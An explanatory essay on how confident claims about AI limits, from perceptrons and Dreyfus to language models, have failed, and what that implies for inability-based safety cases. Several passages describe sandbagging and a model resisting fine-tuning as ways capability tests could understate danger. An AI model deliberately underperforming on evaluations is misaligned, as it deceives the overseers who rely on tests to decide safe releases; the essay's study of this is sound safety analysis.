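# How often confident claims about what AI cannot do have failed, and what that means for safety cases based on inability

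## What does it mean to say that an AI cannot do something?

For about sixty years, people who study artificial intelligence have argued over what it will never be able to do. Many of these arguments are about a whole method, such as neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's chatbots. Newer ones are about a single model, or trained program. Before releasing a model, developers such as Anthropic and Google test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If they find that it could not, that is often part of their reason for thinking the release is safe. So it matters how often such confident claims turn out to be wrong, and whether the record of older claims is relevant to the newer ones.

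The word "cannot" covers three different claims here. A capability-ceiling claim is that no system built with a given learning method will ever do a named task, however far the method is developed. An inability claim is that one particular model cannot do the task, however people use it. A test result shows only that the model did not do the task when its testers asked. If a capability-ceiling claim is true, the matching inability claim is true of every model of that kind, and every honest test of those models will end in failure. But a model's failure on a test does not prove that it is unable to do the task, and its inability would not prove that every model built with the same method is unable to do it.

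Evening classes in Finnish are a fair comparison. Anna has taken them for ten years and can hold a conversation across a table. When an examiner rings her without warning on a bad line, she does not get out a sentence. She failed to hold a conversation in Finnish on the telephone, but it would be false to say that she cannot hold one. Ben joined the class last week and cannot hold a conversation in Finnish, however patient his listener. It would still be false to say that nobody learns to do so from evening classes, because Anna did.

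The philosopher David Lewis used the same language as an example in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). He wrote that an ape cannot speak Finnish but that he himself could, since nothing about his larynx or nervous system prevented it. He added that he could not work as an interpreter in Helsinki, because he had never learned the language. On Lewis's account, saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. A capability-ceiling claim holds only the method fixed and lets the system's size, its training data and its builders' ingenuity vary. An inability claim holds the trained model fixed as well. A test result also fixes the wording of the questions, the tools, the time allowed and the chance variation in that run. The fewer facts a claim holds fixed, the more ways it can be wrong. A capability-ceiling claim is false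 if any system built with the method does the task, and an inability claim is false if any way of using the model gets it to do the task, but later events cannot refute an accurate test result.

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* says that a language model has an ability if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. The background conditions include the prompt (the text that people give the model) and the software around the model. "Cannot" then means that no such set of conditions exists, which is a very broad claim given that testers only try a few sets. A model that refuses a request or deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging") has not attempted the task, so its failure is not evidence of inability.

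Even when a model tries to do a task, its failure can mislead testers about its abilities. Language models have often miscounted the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) traces the error to the model receiving the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which is closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count. Tests for dangerous abilities can also mislead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

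### Safety cases

Developers who want to base a decision on an inability claim usually argue for it from test results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes their spread to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that following design rules made a plant or a railway safe. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though practitioners mostly think they do.

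A safety case starts from objectives that define "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the probability of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Arguments and evidence must then show that the system meets the objectives. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, including for how long.

The strength of an inability claim depends on its scope, which tends to get too little attention. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a sample claim that a system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Read literally, this covers any amount of further training. A model with enough further training is really a new model, so the inability claim comes close to claiming a capability ceiling. (The same sample also cites training the system to refuse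 dangerous requests, which affects what the model does rather than what it could do.) The sketch by Buhl and colleagues makes a more modest claim. It allows for one year of expected improvement in prompts and surrounding software, and for further training with more than a tenth of the original training's computing power. Beyond those buffers, the developer must prepare a new case.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence to show how the parts of a safety case connect. It starts with a claim that nobody could check directly, for example that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. An argument replaces this claim with more specific ones, mainly in one of two ways. Decomposition splits the claim into parts, such as one claim for each route to harm. Substitution replaces it with a claim about something similar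 that people can measure. The process continues until the claims are specific enough for evidence, such as a test score or an expert review, to support them. Each step depends on a side-claim, either that the list of parts is complete or that the thing measured is a good stand-in for the real thing. A defeater is a fact or doubt that invalidates a step unless it is rebutted, and most of the interesting defeaters challenge the side-claims.

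An inability argument can aim to show that a model falls below a capability threshold, a level of ability at which many AI developers' safety policies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives a recent example. In September 2026, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, at which it would replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic held this second judgement, an inability claim, "with some uncertainty".

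### The standard inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments available to a developer into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. Perhaps the robber is an infant (inability), or is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or perhaps the head of the security service vouches for the diamond (deference). An inability argument is the part of a safety case which holds that a model is too weak to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. Its standard form has six premises:

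1. A red team, a group of specialists who play the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which means further training aimed at them, for example on demonstrations by people.
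4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
5. The system will go on failing them throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is competitive enough with users and with the AI system at finding harmful strategies.

Testers observe only that the model fails the proxy task after fine-tuning. The rest of the safety case is needed to turn that result into a claim of inability and to keep the claim true for a while. The core inference is that a model able to cause the harm could also do the proxy task, and this model cannot do the proxy task, so it cannot cause the harm. This works only if the proxy task is a necessary part of causing the harm, or at least easier. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can set up an account by itself on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs,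 as a proxy for whether it can survive and make money on the internet. A model that cannot open an account presumably cannot earn a living, but one that found a way to earn money without an account would fail the proxy task and still support itself.

The premise about fine-tuning is a claim about elicitation: the prompting, tools, computing time or further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues list several ways for fine-tuning to fall short. The model might be able to do the task by a different route from the one in the demonstrations, the training run might simply fail, the examples might be too few or too alike, and a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. They concede that the assumptions behind the method are not well understood. (Evidence on the resulting elicitation gap, between what a test showed and what better use of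 the same model can produce, comes later.)

They also acknowledge that a red team will inevitably miss some strategies. To allow for this, they propose a safety margin, a comfortable gap between the model's measured ability and the threshold it must stay below. Testers can gauge the margin by trying the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. Some such allowance seems necessary, since doubts about six premises add up. If each premise were independent and 95% likely to be true, all six would be true only about 74% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because independence is unrealistic and the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false.

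### A worked example: cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues fill in this outline for cyberattacks. Their paper provides a template for developers to complete and contains no results for a real model.

It begins with a risk model, made up of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, an AI system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. Developers should examine at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This step can already lead to a mistaken "cannot", first because governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. Second, what is easy for people is not always easy for models, as the miscounted letters show, so a model's failure at the easiest attack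 is weaker evidence that it would fail at harder ones than a person's failure would be.

Nobody can list novel kinds of attack in advance, so Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch for them after release and be ready to withdraw the model. They name two defeaters for this plan: harm may occur before monitoring detects it, and a developer has strong incentives not to switch off its own product. Feakins and colleagues also object to the form of this step in the argument, because the claim that the system poses no novel risk rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

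The template's proxy tasks are two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and the other tests exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. The AI system must not raise the non-experts' scores to the apprentices' level. The developer has a commercial incentive to choose tasks that its model does badly. Separate exercises may also fail to measure what the skills can achieve together, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers.

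Testers can let the model work alone, let it work under human supervision, or measure how much it helps a human volunteer. Goemans and colleagues want several of these settings tested, because a skilled attacker could build an automated agent around the model that does more than the attacker could by chatting with it. For the most demanding risk models, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains become small. Even then, a hostile state might have better training data than the testers, and people who find better ways to use a model do not always publish them. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would also make the result unreliable. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called it hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes "deliberate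 underperformance" in a separate heading, just before the conclusion on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

If all this goes well, it shows only that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery exercises. The safety case then infers that the system cannot find such weaknesses, so it cannot lift a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, so (with similar findings for the other risk models) it poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attack, and finally no unacceptable cyber risk. Each step broadens the claim without adding any testing. The argument also relies on two side-claims that Goemans and colleagues openly mark as having no evidence: that evaluators have thought of every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and of every important reason why a test might understate the model's abilities.

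Feakins and colleagues think the problem goes beyond any single step. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. They think much of the AI literature treats a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. That seems a fair description of an inability argument, though such arguments may be unavoidable while nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design.

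Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong for weak systems and poor for very capable ones, and predicted that developers would come to rely on control instead. This has largely happened in computer security. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released, and offers it to the general public only in the version with extra safeguards. But developers still make inability claims at higher thresholds, as with novel weapons, and in new areas, such as misalignment. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first claim in the argument about misaligned models is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that they might have stronger ones than the company believes.

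The historical record consists mostly of capability-ceiling claims, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to inability arguments. A capability-ceiling claim covers systems that nobody has built yet and has no expiry date, whereas an inability argument covers a model that testers already have, for a limited period and ideally with a margin. On the other hand, the developer making an inability argument usually wants to release the model, and both kinds of claim are based on inferring from observed failures that no success will follow. It is therefore unclear whether the record of claims about whole methods tells us anything about whether a particular model is too weak to do harm, or about what it means when that model fails a test.

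## What were computers and early neural networks said to be unable to do, and what happened?

Critics of AI made claims about its limits long before anyone had a dangerous model to test. Four of these claims, published between 1965 and 1988, still come up in arguments about what machines cannot do. People tend to remember them as stronger than they were, so this section covers their original wording and what had changed by the time a machine did the thing in question.

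### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in 1958. It decides in two stages whether a picture fits a pattern. First, a set of simple detectors each check some of the points in the picture. Then the machine multiplies each detector's answer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and accepts the picture if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, asked what such a machine could compute with the best possible weights. Their answers are capability-ceiling claims that, unusually, come with proofs.

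The smallest failure involves something like a staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up, a condition that logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR. Suppose that each detector reports on one switch (1 for up, 0 for down), that the weights are *a* and *b*, and that the threshold is *t*. Then the weights have to satisfy four conditions:

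- Both switches down, light off: 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first up, light on: *a* > *t*
- Only the second up, light on: *b* > *t*
- Both up, light off: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all four conditions, whatever training procedure is used.

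One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) shows a network in which this "hidden" unit turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives 1 from each input that is on, loses 2 if the hidden unit is on, and turns on if its total is above 0.5. Its total is 1 when one input is on, so it turns on, but 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on, so it stays off.

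XOR is the two-point case of parity, the question of whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* give the general theorem that a perceptron can compute parity for a picture of *n* points only if at least one of its detectors depends on all *n*. The hidden unit above is consistent with this theorem because it depends on both inputs.

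The connectedness result is about whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert first proved it for perceptrons whose detectors each cover only a small patch of the picture. They took a long figure in two pieces, which the machine should reject. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. Each single change therefore has to raise the total above the threshold. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so making both changes adds the two increases together, and the machine accepts a figure it should reject, which is the same contradiction as in XOR. Minsky and Papert also showed that detectors limited to a fixed number of points fail, wherever those points are. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some detectors would have to take in many hundreds of points each, which is too many to sensibly call them simple. But some tasks that sound just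 as hard are easy for a perceptron. It can test whether a figure is convex by checking only three points at a time.

These theorems still hold, but the book's judgement about networks with many layers failed. Minsky and Papert saw no reason why the virtues of the single-layer machine should carry over, and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". The virtue they had most in mind was a learning theorem, which guarantees that a simple procedure will find the right weights for a perceptron if they exist. Nobody had anything comparable for hidden layers. Past experiments also gave them reason for doubt. Perhaps a hundred groups had tried perceptrons and similar machines, which generally did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and making them bigger or running them for longer usually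 didn't help much.

Minsky and Papert doubted whether anyone would find a good way to train layered networks, but they did not question what such networks could compute in principle. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that layers of threshold units can compute any function of on/off inputs (Liu, 2024, *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*), and Minsky and Papert themselves remarked that one could build a universal computer out of such units.

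Rumelhart and colleagues published a training procedure called back-propagation. The network first computes its output for a training example, layer by layer. The procedure compares this output with the correct answer to get an error for each output unit. It then works backwards, giving each hidden unit a share of the error according to how strongly that unit's connections contributed to it. Finally, it changes each weight in proportion to the error at the receiving unit and the activity of the sending unit. The units must respond smoothly to small changes in their inputs, so back-propagation could not use the perceptron's hard thresholds. A second paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), singled out the ability to create useful new features as the difference from the perceptron procedure. The new networks learned the feature detectors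 that a perceptron's designer had to supply.

Minsky and Papert had allowed that somebody might prove them wrong by discovering a powerful convergence theorem for networks with many layers. Nobody found one. Back-propagation has no guarantee of success and can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even when much better ones exist. But Rumelhart and colleagues found that this did not matter in a wide variety of tasks, so the lack of a theorem was a poor reason for pessimism.

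Cheap computing was also missing in 1969, and its absence may have mattered more. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes Minsky's recollection that he gave up on large random networks in the 1950s partly because he might need "thousands or millions of neurons" and could not afford them. It also quotes Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, on his time as a graduate student in the early 1980s. He and his friends taught a network XOR, tried it on a real problem, and gave up when it had not converged after a second day. Norvig thinks computing power made the biggest difference to what came later. If he is right, the observation that bigger machines did not help was accurate, but only for a range of sizes far too small to show whether much bigger ones would.

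O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls Minsky and Papert's remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, since they labelled it an intuition and asked others to test it. The remark also probably did less damage than is commonly believed, since Liu dates the first decline in neural network research to about 1965, four years before their book. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert told the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, and he conceded that the book proved much less than its readers believed. But in the prologue to their 1988 edition, he and Minsky wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969.

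### Dreyfus on chess and everything else

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made much broader claims than Minsky and Papert, with much less proof. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired him to assess the AI programme of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that they had shown that computers could solve certain kinds of problem, but that they were on the wrong track with regard to intelligence. People remember his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), mostly for a sentence on chess: "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was a fair description of chess programs in 1965, since Newell and Simon's program had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice.

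He set out his claims about the future in a table that sorts intelligent activities into four areas. He thought computers could handle two of them, rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses. The third area included chess and Go, where nobody can list every possibility, and he thought it was amenable to computers "to only a small extent". The fourth area included translating natural language, guessing riddles and recognising varied or distorted patterns, and he called it "totally intractable".

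Dreyfus's best illustration of his reasoning also came from chess. A program needs some definition of when a piece is in danger. That depends on whether a less valuable piece defends it, who is ahead, who has the initiative, and whether a capture would allow a forced mate. But to work out some of those things, the program must already know which pieces are in danger. A complete definition would therefore be circular, while a crude one would make the program play crudely. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem by making their definitions only as precise as the current move requires. He called this ambiguity tolerance and held that a digital computer lacks it by definition.

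Dreyfus himself lost to a computer within two years. His opponent in 1967 was Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* preserves the game. Papert's reply to the report, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", with a subsection headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". It took until 1997 for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had no complete definition of danger. Its builders gave it rough scoring rules and enough speed to apply them to about 200 million positions a second, so a threat that the rules missed would often show up a few moves further on. Dreyfus had seen evidence for this approach. He noted that in every comparison made so far, programs without human-style shortcuts had done at least as well as programs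 that used them. He did not think this could continue in chess, because the number of positions grows so quickly.

In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. This result fits Dreyfus's views better. His table lists the proper way to play chess or Go as "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a reasonable description of AlphaGo's method. AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on a huge number of positions, to judge the board as a whole and suggest moves, and a search to check those moves.

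Dreyfus's defenders say that his real target was symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from explicit rules written by people. On that reading, his criticism held up well. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes disappointment as the main theme of the field's first decades. Methods that worked on toy problems did not scale up, the techniques that mastered chess had little relevance to other tasks, and Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s, mostly showed the limits of symbolic AI. Dreyfus had spotted the pattern of early success followed by stagnation when the field was barely ten years old and most of its leaders were promising the opposite.

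But his claim went beyond rules. He wrote that significant progress in the two hard areas would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Today's systems translate, explain riddles and recognise distorted pictures on digital computers. Nobody wrote their rules, but a neural network on an ordinary chip is still a program, so the claim as he wrote it is false. His mistake was to treat the machine and the method it runs as one thing. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Programmers eventually got something like it by simulating it on the kind of computer they already had.

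Dreyfus's title compares AI research to alchemy. He wrote that the alchemists, after centuries of failure, still refused to believe that nobody can transmute metals "on the chemical level". He was right that chemistry cannot do it, but physicists can transmute metals in minute quantities, at great expense, by working on the nucleus.

Dreyfus broadened the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), claiming that people make sense of the world because they have bodies, needs and a situation to deal with, and that a computer has none of these. This is harder to test because it is partly a claim about what understanding is. As a prediction about performance, it has not done well, since chatbots without bodies hold competent conversations about most everyday situations.

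### The past tense of English verbs

The other two disputes began in one 1988 issue of the journal *Cognition*. The first was about the English past tense. Children learning English often say "brought" correctly, later start saying "bringed", and eventually go back to "brought". The usual explanation was that they had learned the rule of adding "-ed" and were applying it too widely. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986) built a network with no rules in it that turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. They trained it on ten common verbs and then added 410 more, and it went through a phase of similar errors. They suggested that rules might be no more than a convenient description of what such a network does.

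Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) criticized the past-tense model in detail in *On Language and Connectionism*. It got about a third of the new regular verbs wrong, and for "mailed" it produced "membled". Its childlike phase began just when the trainers switched from a few mostly irregular verbs to many mostly regular ones, and they argued that nothing similar happens to a child's vocabulary. It could also learn rules that no human language has, such as reversing the sounds in a word. One of their objections was effectively a proof. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", so no system that receives only the sound can get both right.

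Pinker and Prince traced many of these failures to the network's architecture, but they did not claim to prove that no network could produce past tenses. They concluded that psychologists could not explain human language without rules, which makes the outcome harder to judge than that of the chess claim.

Rumelhart and McClelland's model was easy to criticize partly because it had a single layer of adjustable weights, trained with Rosenblatt's procedure, and so had the weaknesses of a perceptron. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell (2018) repeated the exercise with a more modern design. Their network read a verb and wrote its past tense one sound at a time, using a mechanism called attention to refer back to any part of the verb as it wrote. It learned nearly all the verbs in its training set, including the irregular ones, and rarely made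 mistakes on regular verbs it had not seen. That settled the question of whether a network could perform the task, which anyone can now check with a chatbot.

The psychological claim has held up better. Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network's treatment of invented verbs resembled people's. *Are We There Yet?* (Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater, 2019) reports that this resemblance varied a lot when the same network was trained repeatedly from different random starting points. Even the pooled runs fitted people's judgements less well than an older rule-based model did. So a network can do the task, but it may well not do it the way people do, and that was Pinker and Prince's main concern.

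### Combining familiar parts

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised a more general problem. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and thought it needed an explanation. If the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts, as a grammar builds sentences, systematicity is easy to explain, because both thoughts have the same parts and the same operations apply to them. In a neural network, the two thoughts could be unrelated patterns of activity. A designer could train a network to handle both, but could just as well train one to handle only the first.

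Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in the design of a neural network makes it systematic, so networks do not explain why people are. They did not say that networks could never be systematic. They added that a network that reliably worked with reusable parts would merely implement the older kind of theory, much as transistors implement a computer program.

For thirty years, the argument stayed largely philosophical. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* turned it into a test called SCAN, which has about 20,000 simple commands, such as "jump twice and walk left", that a network must translate into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands, networks got more than 99% of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself and on the other verbs in every kind of combination, and tested whether the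 networks could combine "jump" with words like "twice" and "left". A person would find this trivial, but the best network got about 1% right. The best result was about 20% when commands required longer sequences of actions than those in training.

This result looked like strong support for Fodor and Pylyshyn. It still holds for those networks with that training, but it turned out to be less informative about neural networks in general. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2021) tested transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, on a related test called COGS. They raised accuracy from 35% to 81% by changing details such as how the network keeps track of word positions and when training stops. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave SCAN's length test to an OpenAI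 model trained on general text and code. The model got 16% right with an ordinary prompt that showed worked reasoning, and over 99% with a prompt that included 14 worked examples and had it first break the command into shorter ones.

Lake and Baroni later reported a positive result themselves. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own invented words and rules for combining them, so the network had to work out each vocabulary from a few examples instead of memorising it. On a test of this kind, 25 people gave the expected answer about 80% of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. On SCAN's "jump" test, the same approach got more than 99% right, but it failed completely on the length test and on sentence structures it had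 not practised.

Researchers still disagree about what this shows. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Tim Woydt and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 2023 method works only in a very narrow setting, and that no neural network has yet learned to combine concepts as people do. *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug, 2025) reports that standard networks learn to combine familiar parts in new ways if they are large enough and their training covers enough of the possible combinations. These findings are compatible. People seem to need far fewer combinations than networks do, and that difference may be what is left of the original argument.

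### Did later systems just add what the critics said was missing?

The critics' best defence is that they identified what was missing, and that machines succeeded once somebody supplied it. There is much truth in this. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron needs detectors that take in much of the picture at once, and the networks that succeeded learned such detectors. Dreyfus said machines lacked a sense of the whole board, and AlphaGo had something like one. Attention lets a network copy any part of its input, whatever it contains, which is close to what Pinker and Prince meant by a rule that applies to any verb. Lake and Baroni's puzzles train networks in the skill that Fodor and Pylyshyn said they had no reason to acquire. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people wrote the examples that showed the model how to break a command into parts.

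The defence is weaker for Dreyfus, who said that the missing ingredient could not run on a digital computer at all. It is also too easy for Fodor and Pylyshyn to use, because if every systematic network counts as an implementation of their theory, no network could be evidence against it. Even a correct diagnosis is little use for predicting what machines will do without some idea of how hard the missing piece will be to add, and that difficulty varied greatly. It took sixteen years from the publication of *Perceptrons* to work out how to train hidden layers, whereas SCAN's length test was passed after four years by a model that needed only a different prompt.

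## How have claims about the limits of language models fared?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers make chatbots by training these models further to be useful. Since about 2020, most new claims about what AI cannot do have concerned language models, and the disputes have moved much faster than those about chess and grammar. Researchers overturned some of the claims below in under two years.

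Some of these claims are about behaviour and some are about understanding. Anyone can test the claim that models cannot multiply four-digit numbers by giving them problems and counting the right answers, but even a perfect score might not settle whether they understand multiplication. Both kinds of claim often appeared in the same paper, and readers then took evidence about one as evidence about the other.

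### Learning meaning from text alone

The linguists Bender and Koller made the broadest claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where they argued that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...". They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language. In their view, understanding a sentence requires working back from the expression to the intention, and a learner that sees only text has no access to intentions, no matter how much text it sees.

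Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but then a bear chases the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, so Bender and Koller expected it to fail here. They tried the question on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

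*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that, as a claim about understanding, this is close to being true by definition. If understanding means connecting expressions to intentions, and the training data contains no intentions, then the system does not understand, whatever it can do. Bender and Koller's remarks on translation show how little any performance could count against their claim. They allowed that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if models that never saw paired translations learned to translate as well as models that did, but then suggested that such a result might instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that "understanding" covers several things. Text is obviously enough for learning how words and ideas relate to each other, but not for learning to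 move around in the world.

They also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They reasoned that people constantly come up with new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, restates this as the claim that more complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus. This prediction has done badly. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces a well-known test in which researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat and spreading the eggs over it in a square to support the laptop. This answer is about as good as most people's, and it seems unlikely to have been memorised.

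Bender and Koller also imagined asking a model trained only on computer code to say what a program outputs, a test that is easier to score than their first. They called it ridiculous because code alone doesn't show what running it does. In *CRUXEval* (2024), Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4 short Python functions and asked for their outputs. It got 81% right when it reasoned step by step. Bender and Koller had conceded that public code includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, but thought a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise them. Later models seem not to have needed that help.

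Bender and Koller's best defence is that chatbots fall outside their claim. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and said that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. GPT-4 also learned from people's ratings of its answers, and newer models learn from pictures. The defence is fair, though most researchers think the prediction stage supplies most of what these models know. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds evidence that separate models trained on text, images or sound arrange concepts similarly, with related things close together, and argues that this undermines the claim that meaning requires sensory experience. Bender and Koller had already called such similarity a weak reflection of meaning, so it is unlikely to persuade them. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) notes that researchers disagree on whether meaning can be learned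 from text even in principle, and that the usual benchmarks cannot separate form from meaning. The claim about understanding therefore can't be tested as it stands. The prediction about behaviour looks refuted, though the models that refuted it may not be the kind it covered.

### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more concrete claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun said that "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this", and that a machine trained on text, however powerful, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", would never learn it. Retellings usually include the GPT-5000 remark but omit "I believe", which qualifies only his premise about what people have written down.

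Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year. *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) describes a similar test, with a vase in the middle of a round table one metre across. Asked what happens if someone pushes the vase 51 cm, ChatGPT answered that it would pass the edge and fall. When asked a follow-up question, it added that a glass vase would probably shatter on a paved floor. Models now get LeCun's own question right too, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transcript of his interview explains the answer. They also answer variations on it correctly. Somebody may have written the fact down, or a model may be able to piece it together from thousands of passages about trays, trains and removal vans. LeCun's argument required both possibilities to be false. His example has been refuted, and scale seems to be the main reason.

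LeCun gave a more general reason for the claim two years later on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A large model trains on roughly 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text. A four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the optic nerve, some fifty times as much, based on about 16,000 waking hours at about 20 megabytes a second. Fridman objected that text is highly compressed, which seems right, since a child learns little from most of those bytes. By then LeCun was also more careful. Asked whether predicting words could produce a good model of the world, he said "most probably no", and he limited his pessimism about physical intuition to the type of language model then in use.

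He has since left Meta to test the idea. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he raised a reported $1 billion for a company that builds "world models", and still holds that language models will not lead to real intelligence. He defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026).

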